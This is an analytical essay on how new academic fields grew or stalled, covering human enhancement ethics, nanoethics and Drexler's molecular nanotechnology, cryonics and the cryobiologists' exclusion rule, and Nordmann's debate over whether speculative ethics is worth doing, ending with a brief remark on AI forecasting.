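*Human Enhancement Ethics* (2008), an introduction by Bostrom and Savulescu, describes a political division between transhumanists and "bioconservatives", who oppose any substantial change to human biology. Think tanks and activist organisations had already formed around the issue. But the terms of the dispute were not yet settled, so Bostrom and Savulescu suggest that academic bioethicists might have a "window of opportunity" to influence it before it became a fixed ideological contest.

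This was skilful framing, in Frickel and Gross's sense, because Bostrom and Savulescu were asking bioethicists to reason carefully while others campaigned, which bioethicists already thought they were good at. The invitation was not neutral, since Bostrom had co-founded one of the activist organisations ten years earlier. In the introduction, he and Savulescu also make fun of the philosopher Michael Sandel, a member of the President's Council, who feared that the drive to master nature would destroy people's "openness to the unbidden". They suggest that regulators could list this loss as a side effect on the label of memory pills. Still, they printed Sandel's chapter and others critical of enhancement, which an activist newsletter would have been less likely to do.

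### From activists' claims to questions of justice, parental duty and fairness

Many contributors took a claim that activists were fighting over and turned it into a question that moral philosophers already knew how to discuss.

Peter Singer's chapter is about justice. Some enthusiasts wanted parents to be free to buy genetic improvements for their children, which Robert Nozick had called a "genetic supermarket". Singer points out that some advantages are positional, meaning that they benefit a person only if others lack them. A child who grows six inches taller may benefit, but if every child does, nobody stands out and everyone needs more food and larger cars. A free market could therefore lead parents to spend a great deal on changes that leave no one better off. Other improvements would benefit people even if everyone had them. Singer also worries about inequality, which a government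 could reduce by offering the technology to everyone or only to the worst off.

Dan Brock asked what parents owe their children. Critics feared that parents who selected a child's traits would no longer accept the child unconditionally. Brock examined this and several other objections and concluded that selection is not wrong in itself, so opposing a particular use of it requires a further reason. Bostrom and Savulescu added that parents already influence what their children will be like by choosing a partner, deciding when to conceive, and later choosing a school.

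Sport raised the question of fairness. Torbjörn Tännsjö observes that we accept medical interventions that take patients beyond normal functioning but object when athletes use them. He attributes this to a belief that elite sport should reveal the limits of natural talent, and that it is acceptable to admire people who won the genetic lottery. Tännsjö rejects the idea of justice behind this belief, so he sees no need for a separate medical ethics for athletes. Because athletes already take drugs, readers can disagree with him without forecasting anything.

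This change of subject helped with peer review, because a referee could check Singer's reasoning about positional goods without knowing whether anyone would ever sell genes for height. Some of the literature was still speculative, though, in that it asked questions of political philosophy about people who do not exist. Daniel Wikler notes that we restrict the rights of adults with severe cognitive impairments, for instance by barring some of them from voting. He asks whether a future population of much more intelligent people could justly do the same to the rest of us, and tentatively answers yes.

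The change also left enhancement ethics having to justify itself as a separate field. Supporters of enhancement usually argue that new methods resemble old ones that everyone accepts. They say, for example, that taking modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, is much like drinking coffee, and that a notepad improves memory. If they are right, enhancement is not distinct from other technology, and there is little reason to have a field devoted to it. Opponents need the distinction more, because they have to explain why modafinil is objectionable when coffee is not.

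Bostrom and Savulescu doubt that enhancement deserves an academic subfield unless someone can define it in a non-arbitrary way and show that the definition marks a moral difference. Otherwise, they think, ethicists should judge each practice by its own circumstances, such as who has access, who decides and what it costs. Nobody met both conditions to general satisfaction, but the literature kept growing. Evidently a subject can grow without an agreed definition as long as enough people want to argue about what it covers.

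### The topic-modelling study

Bystranowski and colleagues measured how much attention enhancement received in bioethics and the philosophy of medicine. To avoid relying on their own taste in journals, they asked academics on a philosophy mailing list and social media to name the five key journals in the field. Twenty-seven people replied. The team took the seven journals named most often, led by *Bioethics* and the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, and collected the full text of nearly 19,500 articles, commentaries, letters and reviews published since 1971, about 64 million words in total.

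They then used an algorithm called latent Dirichlet allocation, which groups words that tend to occur in the same documents into topics and estimates how much of each document belongs to each topic. Researchers choose how many topics the algorithm produces, but not what the topics are. The team tried ten settings, from 30 topics to 120, and judged that 100 gave the clearest results. They set aside topics that reflected only a style, genre or method, which left 91 that they could interpret as subjects of research. The most likely words in the topic they labelled "Enhancement" include "enhance", "cognitive", "trait" and "bioenhancement".

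This topic's average share of a document rose from 0.03% in 1976–85 to 0.97% in 2011–20, an increase of about 36 times and the largest relative growth of any topic. Public health emergencies came second, at about 25 times.

The increase is so large mainly because enhancement started from almost nothing. Its gain in percentage points ranked only tenth, and the topic on medical research participants gained nearly twice as much. The 91 topics had an average share of about 0.85% each over the whole period, so enhancement had grown to roughly average size. Rueda's claim about record growth is therefore true only of the relative increase in enhancement's share of the texts, not of the number of publications.

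Rueda also repeats Hazem Zohny's observation that Google Scholar returns more results for "human enhancement" than for "poverty ethics" or "preventable disease ethics". This is weaker evidence, because people who write about the ethics of poverty rarely call it "poverty ethics".

Bystranowski and colleagues count enhancement among the topics with a steady upward trend, without the jumps that some other topics showed after particular events. Papers on embryo research multiplied after scientists learned to culture human embryonic stem cells in 1998, and papers on euthanasia multiplied in the early 1990s, after a Dutch official report and several American referendums. Enhancement's steady growth fits a subject that scholars built up by answering one another, although Bystranowski and colleagues acknowledge that a topic model cannot show why anyone chose to write about something.

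The study leaves out books, including the Oxford collection, and the transhumanists' own journal, so it measures how far the main bioethics journals accepted the subject. More than a quarter of the documents come from the *American Journal of Bioethics*, which prints many short commentaries on each main article, so one provocative paper can add a dozen texts to the total. The team repeated its analysis of sudden jumps using only longer texts, but the figures for overall growth come from the full collection.

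The results also support the earlier account of why bioethics grew. More than half of the literature is on topics about patients and research participants, medical professionals, and health institutions. Nine of the ten papers most typical of the topic on research ethics committees are about American rules. Bioethicists still write a great deal about the system that Congress created in response to Tuskegee half a century ago.

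### Gains and losses from having a host

Human enhancement ethics is closer to a well-established specialty within bioethics than to an independent field. It has recognised questions, a large literature and an encyclopedia entry, but its researchers usually hold posts in philosophy or medical ethics, supervise doctoral students in those subjects, use the methods of moral philosophy and publish in bioethics journals.

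Working within bioethics was more successful than trying to build a separate field. The World Transhumanist Association and the Oxford group shared a leading figure and many of the same ideas, but only the Oxford group could offer salaries and approval from referees with no stake in the movement. The comparison is imperfect because Oxford also had money and prestige, and the President's Council had made the subject topical. Still, it suggests that a journal does little for a new subject if only members of the movement value publication in it.

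Bioethics also gave enhancement ethics its opponents. In bioethics journals, transhumanists had to answer critics such as Levin and Sandel, and doing so improved their standing as scholars even when they lost the argument.

Growing inside bioethics narrowed the field's subject. Bostrom's history covers superintelligent machines, molecular nanotechnology and the transfer of minds to computers as well as drugs and genes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by contrast, confines enhancement to biomedical interventions and discusses mind uploading only where it helps to explain them. Bostrom and Savulescu had wanted ethicists to study both the details of particular practices and the long-term future of humanity, including existential risk and artificial intelligence. The encyclopedia's choice of material suggests that bioethicists were more comfortable studying particular practices.

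Enhancement ethics also competes for attention with everything else in medicine. Critics such as Alfred Nordmann think it has received too much, which Rueda disputes. It was not among the ten topics that grew most in 2019 and 2020 compared with the previous decade. Attention to public health emergencies rose more than sixfold as Covid-19 spread, and attention to the modification of inheritable genes tripled after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. Enhancement and gene editing often appear in the same papers, so some of the debate about enhancement may have continued as debate about gene editing.

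It is harder to say how active the subject is in 2025 and 2026, because the journal figures stop in 2020 and Rueda's description of a lively debate dates from 2023. One of the subject's two Oxford centres, the Future of Humanity Institute, closed in 2024. The subject is unlikely to have faded within two or three years, since so many of its authors hold established posts, but we can't tell from this evidence whether it is still growing.

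## Nanoethics, molecular nanotechnology and cryonics: fields that stalled or split from their founders

Bioethicists let writers on human enhancement into their journals and departments, even those they disagreed with. Chemists and biologists were less welcoming to cryonics, the freezing of the dead for possible revival, and to molecular nanotechnology, a proposal to build objects atom by atom with molecule-sized machines. Nanoethics, which studies the moral questions that nanotechnology raises, had government money and a journal before its members agreed on what it was about.

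### Drexler, Smalley and the name "nanotechnology"

The engineer Eric Drexler described molecular nanotechnology in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. Tiny machines called "assemblers" would bond atoms together, a few at a time, in almost any stable pattern. According to Adam Keiper's *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, a 2007 essay in the magazine *The New Atlantis*, enthusiasts thought a factory the size of a microwave oven might turn raw materials into a laptop, and other machines might repair damaged cells or serve as terrible weapons. In 1986, Drexler and colleagues also founded the Foresight Institute, the first organisation devoted to nanotechnology.

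By the 2000s scientists had come to use the word "nanotechnology" for almost any work on matter at the scale of molecules. Most of this work was materials science, and companies were already selling the results in cosmetics and stain-resistant clothing. President Clinton announced a National Nanotechnology Initiative in 2000, and in December 2003 President Bush signed an act that gave it a basis in law. By 2007 the initiative was spending about $1.4 billion a year through more than a dozen federal agencies. According to Keiper, none of the federal research money had gone to Drexler's kind of machine, and the Foresight Institute was "badly adrift", with three presidents in three years. Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, describes Drexler as the field's creator but says the national initiative largely excluded him.

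Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, hollow molecules of carbon. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley argued that assemblers could not work for two reasons. First, to control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to hold all the atoms around the site, not only the one it was adding. Its "fingers" would be made of atoms too, so there would not be room for enough of them. Second, the atoms would stick to the fingers, so the assembler could not release them in the right place.

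On 1 December 2003, *Chemical & Engineering News* printed an exchange of letters between Drexler and Smalley. Drexler said that he had never proposed mechanical fingers that pick up single atoms. He said his assemblers would instead bring reactive molecules together, as the molecular machines that build proteins in living cells already do. Smalley replied that the cell's machinery works in water and so cannot make materials such as steel or crystals of silicon, while machines that worked without water would need a kind of chemistry that nobody knew. He also accused Drexler of frightening children with stories about self-replicating robots.

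The journalist Ed Regis, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thought that Drexler's critics might have decisively defeated him. But the exchange between Drexler and Smalley settled little scientifically because neither had experimental evidence. Smalley identified a serious problem with one design, and Drexler pointed out that nature solves a related problem. In late 2006 the US National Research Council reported that work on the kind of machines Drexler proposed still consisted mainly of "abstract models", and called for experiments.

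In terms of the sociological models, molecular nanotechnology lacked an early result like the one Delbrück and Luria could show to prospective students. If Smalley was right that assemblers could not be built, no such result was possible, and that alone would explain why chemistry departments did not hire people to design them. Doubts about feasibility explain less well why officials excluded Drexler, since a programme of that size could have afforded a few inexpensive tests. *Responsibility through Anticipation?* (Urueña 2022) describes institutional worries about how the public would react to nanotechnology, which the sociologist Arie Rip called "nanophobia-phobia". Officials who shared these worries had good reason to avoid Drexler, whether or not anyone could build the self-replicating machines he described.

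### Nanoethics as an institution

Congress also required the national initiative to spend part of its money on centres to study the social, ethical and environmental effects of nanotechnology. Legislators mentioned its possible use to enhance human intelligence and to develop artificial intelligence beyond human capacity. The two main recipients were centres at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. The journal *NanoEthics* published its first issue in early 2007, and in its first volume Allhoff (2007) described "substantial research funding and an explosion of publication outlets".

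Keiper thought all this was premature. When bioethics began in the 1960s, doctors had been treating patients since ancient times, so philosophers could apply established methods to long-standing problems. Nanoethicists, he argued, often wrote about machines that might prove impossible, and wrote as if current science were bound to lead to futurists' visions. They recommended policies such as arms control for weapons that did not exist, without explaining who could carry out those policies. He also criticized them for taking values such as sustainable development for granted, when ethicists are supposed to examine values.

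The nanotechnology that did exist raised mostly familiar questions. The fear of a "nano-divide" between rich and poor, for example, repeated the 1990s fear of a digital divide. Keiper found broad agreement on only one issue, the need to investigate whether nanoparticles harm people or the environment. In 2002 Vicki Colvin, of Rice University, said her team had been stunned to find no toxicology studies of synthetic nanomaterials. Dozens of studies soon followed, but toxicologists did not need a new branch of ethics to do this work.

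Several people Keiper had criticised replied in the magazine's *Correspondence* pages that summer. Cyrus Mody, Patrick McCray and Jody Roberts, who studied the history of nanotechnology, denied that its subject matter was new. They argued that transistors were becoming small enough to count as nanotechnology, so the microelectronics industry, which was more than fifty years old, would soon be part of it. That industry was responsible for 29 sites on the federal toxic clean-up list in one Californian county, and no group of professional ethicists had ever examined it. They preferred the name "nano studies", modelled on American studies, and wanted historians and sociologists to supply the facts that ethical debate needed.

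Patrick Lin, who directed the small Nanoethics Group, argued that it was better for ethicists to be early than late, since they would almost never be exactly on time. He compared their work to the way governments plan for terrorist attacks without knowing what form they will take. Rosalyn Berne, of the University of Virginia, added that nanoethics would at worst have little effect. Keiper answered that premature ethics could lead to bad policies, and asked whether the world would be better off if universities had employed automobile ethicists in 1900, with a journal called *CarEthics*.

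Mody and his colleagues had the best answer to the charge that nanoethics was premature, but their answer also weakened the case for a separate field. Scholars who study the whole microelectronics industry have plenty of work to do, but little reason to call it nanoethics. Lin's comparison with terrorism is less convincing, because planners can learn from past attacks.

Even people inside the field had doubts. John Weckert, the editor of *NanoEthics*, wrote in the first issue that it was "not clear that the issues will be new in any interesting sense". Allhoff, who had edited a book on the subject with Weckert, Lin and James Moor, argued that nanoethics could be only as coherent as nanotechnology, and that none of its issues was unique to it. *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics* (Ferrari 2010) looks back on an early debate that centred on whether the field was legitimate.

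The journal survived by broadening its scope. In 2022 it still had its original name, but Urueña's article, in the fifteenth volume, is about how to use ideas of the future to govern new technologies of any kind. Another article that year, on biobanks and social robots, cites Nordmann and Rip's *Mind the gap revisited* (2009), which warns against letting the ethics of nanotechnology become speculative. The journal had not obviously shrunk, since the first volume had at least 210 pages and the fifteenth at least 302.

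Many of the researchers broadened their work in the same way, and much of it continued after the name "nanoethics" stalled. The Arizona State centre set out to develop "anticipatory governance", in which scientists, scholars and the public consider where a technology might lead while it is still under development. Urueña dates this approach to about 2008 and a related one, "responsible innovation", to about 2011. Social scientists had seen nanotechnology partly as a chance to test such methods, which could later be used on other technologies.

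Nanoethics lacked questions of its own. It also lacked the kind of steady demand that compulsory review boards had created for bioethics, because the nanotechnology law funded research centres without requiring anyone to consult a nanoethicist before making a decision. The absence of Drexler's assemblers helps explain the lack of questions, since assemblers would have given nanoethicists many that nobody else was studying.

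### Cryonics and the cryobiologists

Cryobiology, the study of how low temperatures affect living things, was the natural academic home for cryonics, and some cryobiologists were friendly at first. The fullest account is *Cold War* (Darwin, 1991), by the cryonicist Mike Darwin, who admits he was one of the "generals" in the later conflict. Darwin recounts how in 1968 Arthur Rowe, later one of the sternest critics of cryonics, gave practical advice to a New York group that was about to freeze a man. Another cryobiologist, Armand Karow, accepted a grant from the group and wrote a column for its newsletter. Five cryobiologists were still on the cryonics societies' scientific advisory council in March 1969.

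By early 1970, Darwin says, colleagues had pressed all of them to resign. Karow told him that he had lost a place on the editorial board of the journal *Cryobiology* because of his connection with cryonics. Later in the decade Harold Meryman, president of the Society for Cryobiology, reportedly threatened to organise a boycott of the company that made storage vessels for frozen bodies. The company stopped supplying them. Darwin's source for this story is an anonymous manager, so it is less certain than the rest.

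In April 1980 the cryobiologist Maxim Persidsky wrote to the California board that regulated funeral directors, urging it to investigate cryonics organisations. He claimed that soon after death, enzymes leak from lysosomes, small sacs inside cells, and digest the cells' structures. Darwin cites a 1972 experiment in which researchers poisoned liver cells in culture and found most of the lysosomes intact four hours later. This is a fair reply to Persidsky's argument about enzymes, but it doesn't show whether anyone could reverse the damage caused by freezing.

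The Society for Cryobiology adopted a formal rule against cryonicists in September 1982. *Cryonics* magazine (1983) reported that members had voted heavily against the cryonicists. The rule, as worded in the Society's *Bylaws* (1995), allowed the governors, by a two-thirds vote, to refuse, suspend or expel anyone who practised or promoted "freezing deceased persons in the anticipation of their reanimation". A member facing expulsion was entitled to fourteen days' notice and could petition the governors in writing.

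Sociologists call this boundary work, meaning the arguments researchers use to decide what and who belongs in their field. It is rarely this explicit. The society also published *Cryobiology*, a leading journal in the field, so the rule meant that the people who ran the journal had officially declared cryonics outside the field.

The society removed the rule in December 2017 and replaced it with a position statement the following year. *Cryonics* (2018), the magazine of the cryonics company Alcor, welcomed the change under the headline "Society for Cryobiology No Longer Openly Hostile to Cryonics". But the society still calls the freezing of a dead person for possible revival "an act of speculation or hope, not science".

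Cryonics lacked a host discipline, which would have given it access to trained researchers and respected journals. But it may have stayed small simply because it does not work. Alcor reported more than 260 frozen patients by 2026, according to EBSCO, and nobody has revived one. Supporters include academics who signed Biostasis' *Scientists' Open Letter on Cryonics*, which calls it "a legitimate science-based endeavor". But Corey Turnbull, a member of the Cryonics Society of Canada, told CMAJ for *Spending eternity in liquid nitrogen* (2012) that he saw no evidence that it had strong odds of succeeding.

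Doubts about revival best explain why so few people sign up for cryonics, but they do not explain why cryobiologists became more hostile to it between 1968 and 1982. Darwin mentions no discovery in those years that made revival look less likely. More plausibly, cryobiologists had begun to worry about their own reputation, but Darwin's account cannot establish this because he was one of their opponents.

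### Muehlhauser's study of early field growth

Muehlhauser, who had interviewed Frickel in 2014, did his study for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving. He gathered possible cases from histories of philanthropy, colleagues' suggestions and his own reading. He then chose mainly those that resembled research on risks from advanced AI, as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, and those with good sources. Open Philanthropy had an interest in the answer because it was already funding that research and expected to apply the lessons there first.

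He concluded mainly that donors have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as fellowships, conferences and professorships, and that these often work. That conclusion suited a foundation with money to spend on such methods, but he also reported results that suited it less well. Environmentalism, for instance, grew mostly without a strategy set by large donors, and he thought neoliberal economics had succeeded largely because its policies benefited rich people who could pay to promote it.

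Muehlhauser's examples of especially slow growth were cryonics and molecular nanotechnology. In both, he found, early supporters sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and dismissed established scientists in the nearest discipline. Those scientists resented the publicity and worked to keep the newcomers out. Muehlhauser stressed that he was very uncertain whether any of this had much effect, and that the fields might have grown slowly only because their feasibility was doubtful.

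His evidence also came largely from the losing side. His account of the exclusion of cryonicists relies mostly on Darwin, and his account of nanotechnology relies partly on conversations with its early advocates. Darwin's history also complicates the point about publicity. Robert Ettinger's popular book on cryonics came out in 1964, but several cryobiologists were still helping cryonicists four years later.

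Bioethics, the case Muehlhauser studied most thoroughly, suggests that the attitude of the neighbouring profession matters. He follows the historian Robert Baker, who argues that American doctors had largely abandoned medical ethics. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in it. Philosophers and theologians filled the gap, with perhaps $10–20 million from donors and other early funders over about a decade. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional societies kept control of medical ethics, and Baker says bioethicists there remained second-rank authorities. Drexler and the cryonicists had no comparable gap to fill, because chemists and cryobiologists had not abandoned their subjects.

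However, a new field can still succeed when its members are rude to established scholars. Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules, is one of the clearest successes Muehlhauser describes. Douglas Baird, a supporter, recalled colleagues who would spend six weeks on family law and then publish articles explaining that everyone in it was completely wrong. Legal scholars argued back but also adopted the method, and by 1990 two-fifths of federal judges had attended its training seminars. The method produced results quickly. Baird remembered a major law review accepting articles four days after he had the idea for them. A chemist convinced by Drexler's book had no comparable way to turn that conviction into publishable experiments.

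## The objection that speculative ethics is not worth doing

Unlike the chemists, philosophers could write about machines that repair cells or read minds without building anything. By 2009, according to Nordmann and Rip, scholars had produced at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports on the ethical and social aspects of nanotechnology. Some of their colleagues thought much of this effort was wasted. The objection also applies outside nanotechnology, because anyone who argues about a technology that does not exist has to explain why doing so is worthwhile.

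### Nordmann's "if and then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at Darmstadt, made this objection in *If and Then* (2007). He criticised ethicists on both sides of the debates about indefinite life extension, new senses and direct links between minds and machines, all of which would need scientific breakthroughs. He did not object to ethicists discussing glasses, Viagra or cosmetic surgery, whose effects people can already experience.

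Nordmann said that arguments in speculative ethics follow a pattern. The first clause ("if") suggests that something might become possible, and the second ("then") treats it as certain and names a consequence that people must deal with now. He called this "foreshortening" the conditional. For example, someone might argue that if doctors could extend life indefinitely, people might have a right to the treatment, so we must decide who has that right before the treatment arrives. They would be taking for granted that it will arrive.

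Extrapolating from past progress can hide doubts about whether a technology will arrive. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let completely immobilised patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices had handled 2 bits of information a minute in 2002 and 40 about four years later, and the minutes suggested that at a similar rate of progress they might match natural speech by 2020. That forecast depends on what "a similar rate" means. Nordmann equates 40 bits with five letters, so speech at 150 words a minute would need roughly 6,000 bits a minute. If the speed kept multiplying by 20 every four years, the devices would get there by about 2013. If it kept rising by 38 bits a minute every four years, they would need more than six centuries. Nordmann's own objection was that a device that responds to an effort of concentration is not an early version of one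 that transmits thoughts, so there was no trend to extend.

Other writers presented radical enhancement as a continuation of what people already do. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan said that farming, plumbing and clothes were all attempts to transcend our nature. Nordmann answered that plumbing makes the world easier for people with ordinary bodies to live in, but doesn't change their bodies. This is a fair reply about plumbing, but he also has to treat vaccination the same way, even though a vaccine changes the body. His distinction is therefore less clear than he needs it to be.

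### Scarce attention and unintelligible questions

Nordmann also regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource. His main example of neglect was deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for tremors and severe depression that can alter a patient's mood. He argued that ethicists were overlooking this existing technology while they discussed machines that might one day read thoughts.

Nordmann also claims that some questions about radically altered humans are unintelligible. He argues that we cannot imagine ourselves as something other than we are, since we would have to judge the new self by the wishes and values of the old one. For example, he thinks there is no standpoint from which to say whether humanity would be better if more people were like Gandhi or Martin Luther King. Enthusiasts avoid the problem by asking whether separate traits could be stronger, faster or longer-lasting, as an engineer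 might ask about a product. Nordmann says they are then no longer talking about a better human being.

This argument may work against someone who promises a superior kind of human in general, but it is weak against narrower questions. Most people can understand what needing only three hours' sleep would mean, and ask how employers would respond, without viewing human life from outside. Nordmann himself grants that it is easy to wish to play the piano like Glenn Gould.

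People can learn from Descartes's story of a deceiving demon without expecting the demon to exist, and Nordmann was happy for them to discuss enhancement in the same spirit, as a way of asking who they are and what they want. Savulescu and Persson's God Machine would be acceptable on these terms. Nordmann objected when writers presented such stories as foresight. He contrasted this with the response to global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and he pointed out that nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water.

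### A market for ethics

Nordmann and Rip argued that a market for ethics had emerged, and that ethicists had met the demand with an over-supply of speculative work. Research on the ethics of nanotechnology was meant to build public trust and anticipate objections. The most visionary promoters also wanted it, because a philosopher who worries about a mind-reading device makes the device sound more credible. Ethicists were used to working with extreme cases and found them attractive. Almost nobody therefore had a reason to check whether the promoters' promises were plausible.

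An edited book on nanoethics had defended early work by arguing that raising irrelevant concerns does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip replied that this ignored what the ethicists would otherwise have done. They wanted ethicists to examine the quality of promises, and to discuss particular technologies, such as antibacterial surfaces or smaller computer chips, instead of nanotechnology as a whole.

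They gave examples of over-supply but did not measure it. *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science*, a later quantitative study of bioethics journals, found that none of the most prominent papers in its enhancement topic addressed existing technologies, so the best-known work was speculative. A count of papers cannot show whether that work displaced anything more useful. The market might explain why a speculative subject would grow quickly while its technologies get no closer to existing.

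### Keeping the probability

In Nordmann's most striking example, he accepts that if we could conquer ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder. Nordmann does not quote anyone who went quite that far, but he quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner for such research, who saw no difference between preventing a death through medicine and by defeating ageing.

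An example with invented numbers shows the effect of the foreshortening. Suppose a government can spend a sum of money on vaccines, which would certainly save 50,000 lives, or on research into ageing, which would save 10 million lives if it succeeded and none if it failed. The argument for the research is that *if the research would succeed, then refusing to fund it means losing 10 million lives*. If the probability that the research would succeed is *p*, the expected number of lives it would save, meaning the average over many such gambles, is *p* × 10 million.

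| Probability of success (*p*) | Expected lives saved by the research | Compared with 50,000 from vaccines |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped, so in effect 100% | 10,000,000 | 200 times as many |
| 1% | 100,000 | Twice as many |
| 0.5% | 50,000 | The same |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | One fifth as many |

The conditional is equally true in every row, but the decision depends on whether *p* is above or below 0.5%. Leaving out *p* makes anyone who prefers vaccines seem to be needlessly sacrificing millions of lives.

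The table also shows why an unlikely possibility can deserve attention. At 1%, the research will almost certainly fail, but on these figures it is still the better choice. De Jong shares many of Nordmann's worries, but in *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) she accepts this point about technologies that could have vast effects.

She also points out that this argument is difficult to apply to a new technology, because risk is usually defined as probability multiplied by impact and the probabilities may be completely unknown. Nobody could show that the figure for ageing is 1% rather than 0.1%, and the two figures lead to opposite decisions. An advocate can also offset any low probability by raising the stakes. If 10 billion lives were at stake, a 0.0005% chance of success would give the same expected value as the vaccines. An expected value also has to include remote possibilities other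 than the favourable one, including some in which longer lives do great harm, for example by keeping dictators in power.

These are good reasons to distrust a precise answer, but they don't justify acting as if *p* were zero, since zero is also an invented probability and usually harder to defend. It is more honest to give a range, say what evidence would change it, and check whether the decision stays the same across the range. In the example it does not, so the government cannot decide what to do from the numbers alone.

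An ethicist who is deciding what to study also needs to estimate the chance that thinking about the technology now will make a difference. If the treatment has a 1% chance of arriving, and early work has a 10% chance of improving how society handles it, the chance that the work helps is 0.1%. But a few papers cost far less than a medical research programme. The case for early work is strongest when a technology will be hard to change once people depend on it. De Jong describes a trade-off, known as Collingridge's dilemma, in which people at first know too little about a technology to control it well, and by the time they know enough, it may be too entrenched to change.

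### Importance and exploration

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in *NanoEthics* in 2008. Rueda reports her warning that some of today's pressing issues may themselves distract from more important future problems. On this view, ethicists should choose problems by how much they matter. If attention is scarce, that is a reason to direct it where it does the most good, whether the problems are present or future.

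This principle is hard to dispute, and Nordmann can accept it. But how much a future problem matters depends partly on how likely it is, so the dispute is again about *p*. Nordmann doubts that ethicists can tell credible futures from incredible ones and would rather they worked on what they can observe. Roache's side can reply that people have to think about a possibility for a while before they can reasonably dismiss it.

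As a compromise, Armin Grunwald argues that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, provided that writers make clear what kind of knowledge their claims rest on and do not call the result applied ethics. He calls it explorative philosophy. For example, a study of mind-reading devices might clarify what people mean by a private thought, but it would not help a hospital decide what to buy. Grunwald's proposal removes the main danger, that someone will base a policy on a fantasy. But it also makes the work less attractive to funders, because the promise of practical guidance is much of what draws them to ethics.

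De Jong proposes changing the approach as a technology matures. Early on, she thinks, ethicists should study the visions themselves: who promotes them, what values they contain, and who is likely to bear the consequences. As the likely effects become clearer, ethicists can assess them directly. Her main case is quantum technology, where the argument over nanoethics is starting again. In *From Nano to Quantum*, Shelley-Egan and De Jong (2025) warn against treating every issue in quantum ethics as new, and also against assuming that none is.

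Writing about imaginary technologies can also teach us about the present. Johnson and Romanis (2023), in *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics*, discuss writing on artificial placentas, which cannot yet replace pregnancy. One author imagines them arriving in today's health system, where white women choose whether to use them and Black women are pressured into it. The scenario illustrates an existing inequality, but readers need other evidence that the inequality exists. Johnson and Romanis also ask writers to say plainly that they are speculating, so that readers do not assume the technology is inevitable. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* also defends speculation, as a way to raise questions that might otherwise go unasked.

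But if the value of speculation is philosophical, we should expect speculative papers to engage with philosophy. *Discussions on Human Enhancement Meet Science* found that enhancement papers engaged little with central philosophical questions, and that many of the philosophy papers they cited were about the enhancement debate itself. This is a problem for anyone who defends the literature as a contribution to philosophy rather than to policy.

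### Rueda's two problems

Critics of speculative ethics often do not distinguish between objecting to how people do it and objecting to doing it at all. Rueda separates the Methodological Problem of how to study the ethics of future enhancement from the Normative Problem of what justifies spending time and money on it.

Rueda argues that speculative and anticipatory ethics suit different jobs. Speculative ethics tests principles and arguments, and an unrealistic case may do this better than a realistic one. For example, he once imagined an extremely cheap, completely safe pill that made people far more moral than anyone is now. He wanted to show that even with this pill, a programme of moral enhancement to fight climate change would struggle to get everyone to take part. The programme would have more trouble with an ordinary pill.

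The same unreality makes speculative ethics a poor guide to practice. An opinion piece published by the Oxford Martin School imagines "Cognitive Enhancer X", a perfectly safe pill that relieves fatigue, and asks whether a surgeon should have to take it. Answering that question might help us understand a surgeon's duties, but it would not help the Royal College of Surgeons decide what to say about modafinil, which has side effects, affects people differently and may disturb sleep later.

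For practical questions, Rueda prefers anticipatory ethics, which uses systematic foresight. He distinguishes foresight, which considers several possible futures, from forecasting, which predicts what will happen. Researchers using foresight might interview people the technology would affect, consult expert panels, or write scenarios with scientists who know the details. They hope to influence the technology while it is still being developed. Rueda admits that such work can frighten people unnecessarily or make a doubtful future look legitimate, and that uncertainty remains. If no expert has relevant experience, a panel's conclusion may be only a guess that looks more credible because experts made it.

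Not everyone uses his terms. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls its approach both "anticipatory" and "sociotechnical speculative ethics". The label matters less than whether a writer has looked into the facts before recommending anything.

In discussing the Normative Problem, Rueda answers three objections. One is that present problems should come first. He replies that a headache today is less worrying than advanced cancer a year from now, which shows that a problem doesn't matter more just because it is happening now. But the cancer in his comparison is certain, while Nordmann's complaint was about uncertain futures. A better comparison would be between a headache today and a small and unknown chance of cancer.

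Another objection is that ethicists focus on glamorous technologies and neglect more mundane social problems. Rueda agrees that novelty can bias ethicists, but argues that they should judge a problem by its size, not by whether it comes from a new technology or an existing institution.

The objection he takes most seriously is that research on enhancement uses up scarce attention. He accepts that there are probably more important problems, and that ethicists should therefore give future enhancement less attention. But he thinks they should still give it some, since researchers can work on more than one subject in a career, and Nordmann could accept much of this position.

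Rueda then offers four reasons to fund the work. He appeals to academic freedom, but freedom to study a subject does not entitle anyone to public money for it. He says that enhancement raises questions about justice, identity and parenthood that ethicists already care about, but so do many other subjects. His most persuasive reason is that ethical research is cheap and might help society benefit from a technology and avoid expensive mistakes. He adds that if ethicists stay out, only enthusiasts and committed opponents will take part in the public debate. This depends on ethicists having some influence on engineers and governments, and he gives little evidence that they do.

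Rueda's remaining reason is that the work is improving. He cites Nick Agar, a philosopher who thinks that recent writers, himself included, rely less on speculative examples and more on current science. That would answer part of Nordmann's criticism, though Agar is partly assessing his own work.

### How far the objection applies to AI safety

One of Nordmann's examples was artificial intelligence. In 2006 Bostrom had written that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann thought this put the burden of proof on the wrong side, and compared it with creationists' demand that biologists prove evolution absolutely. He was right that failing to rule something out is not evidence for it. But Bostrom had asked only that people consider the possibility, and twenty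 years later that looks more sensible than Nordmann's calling the subject "incredible".

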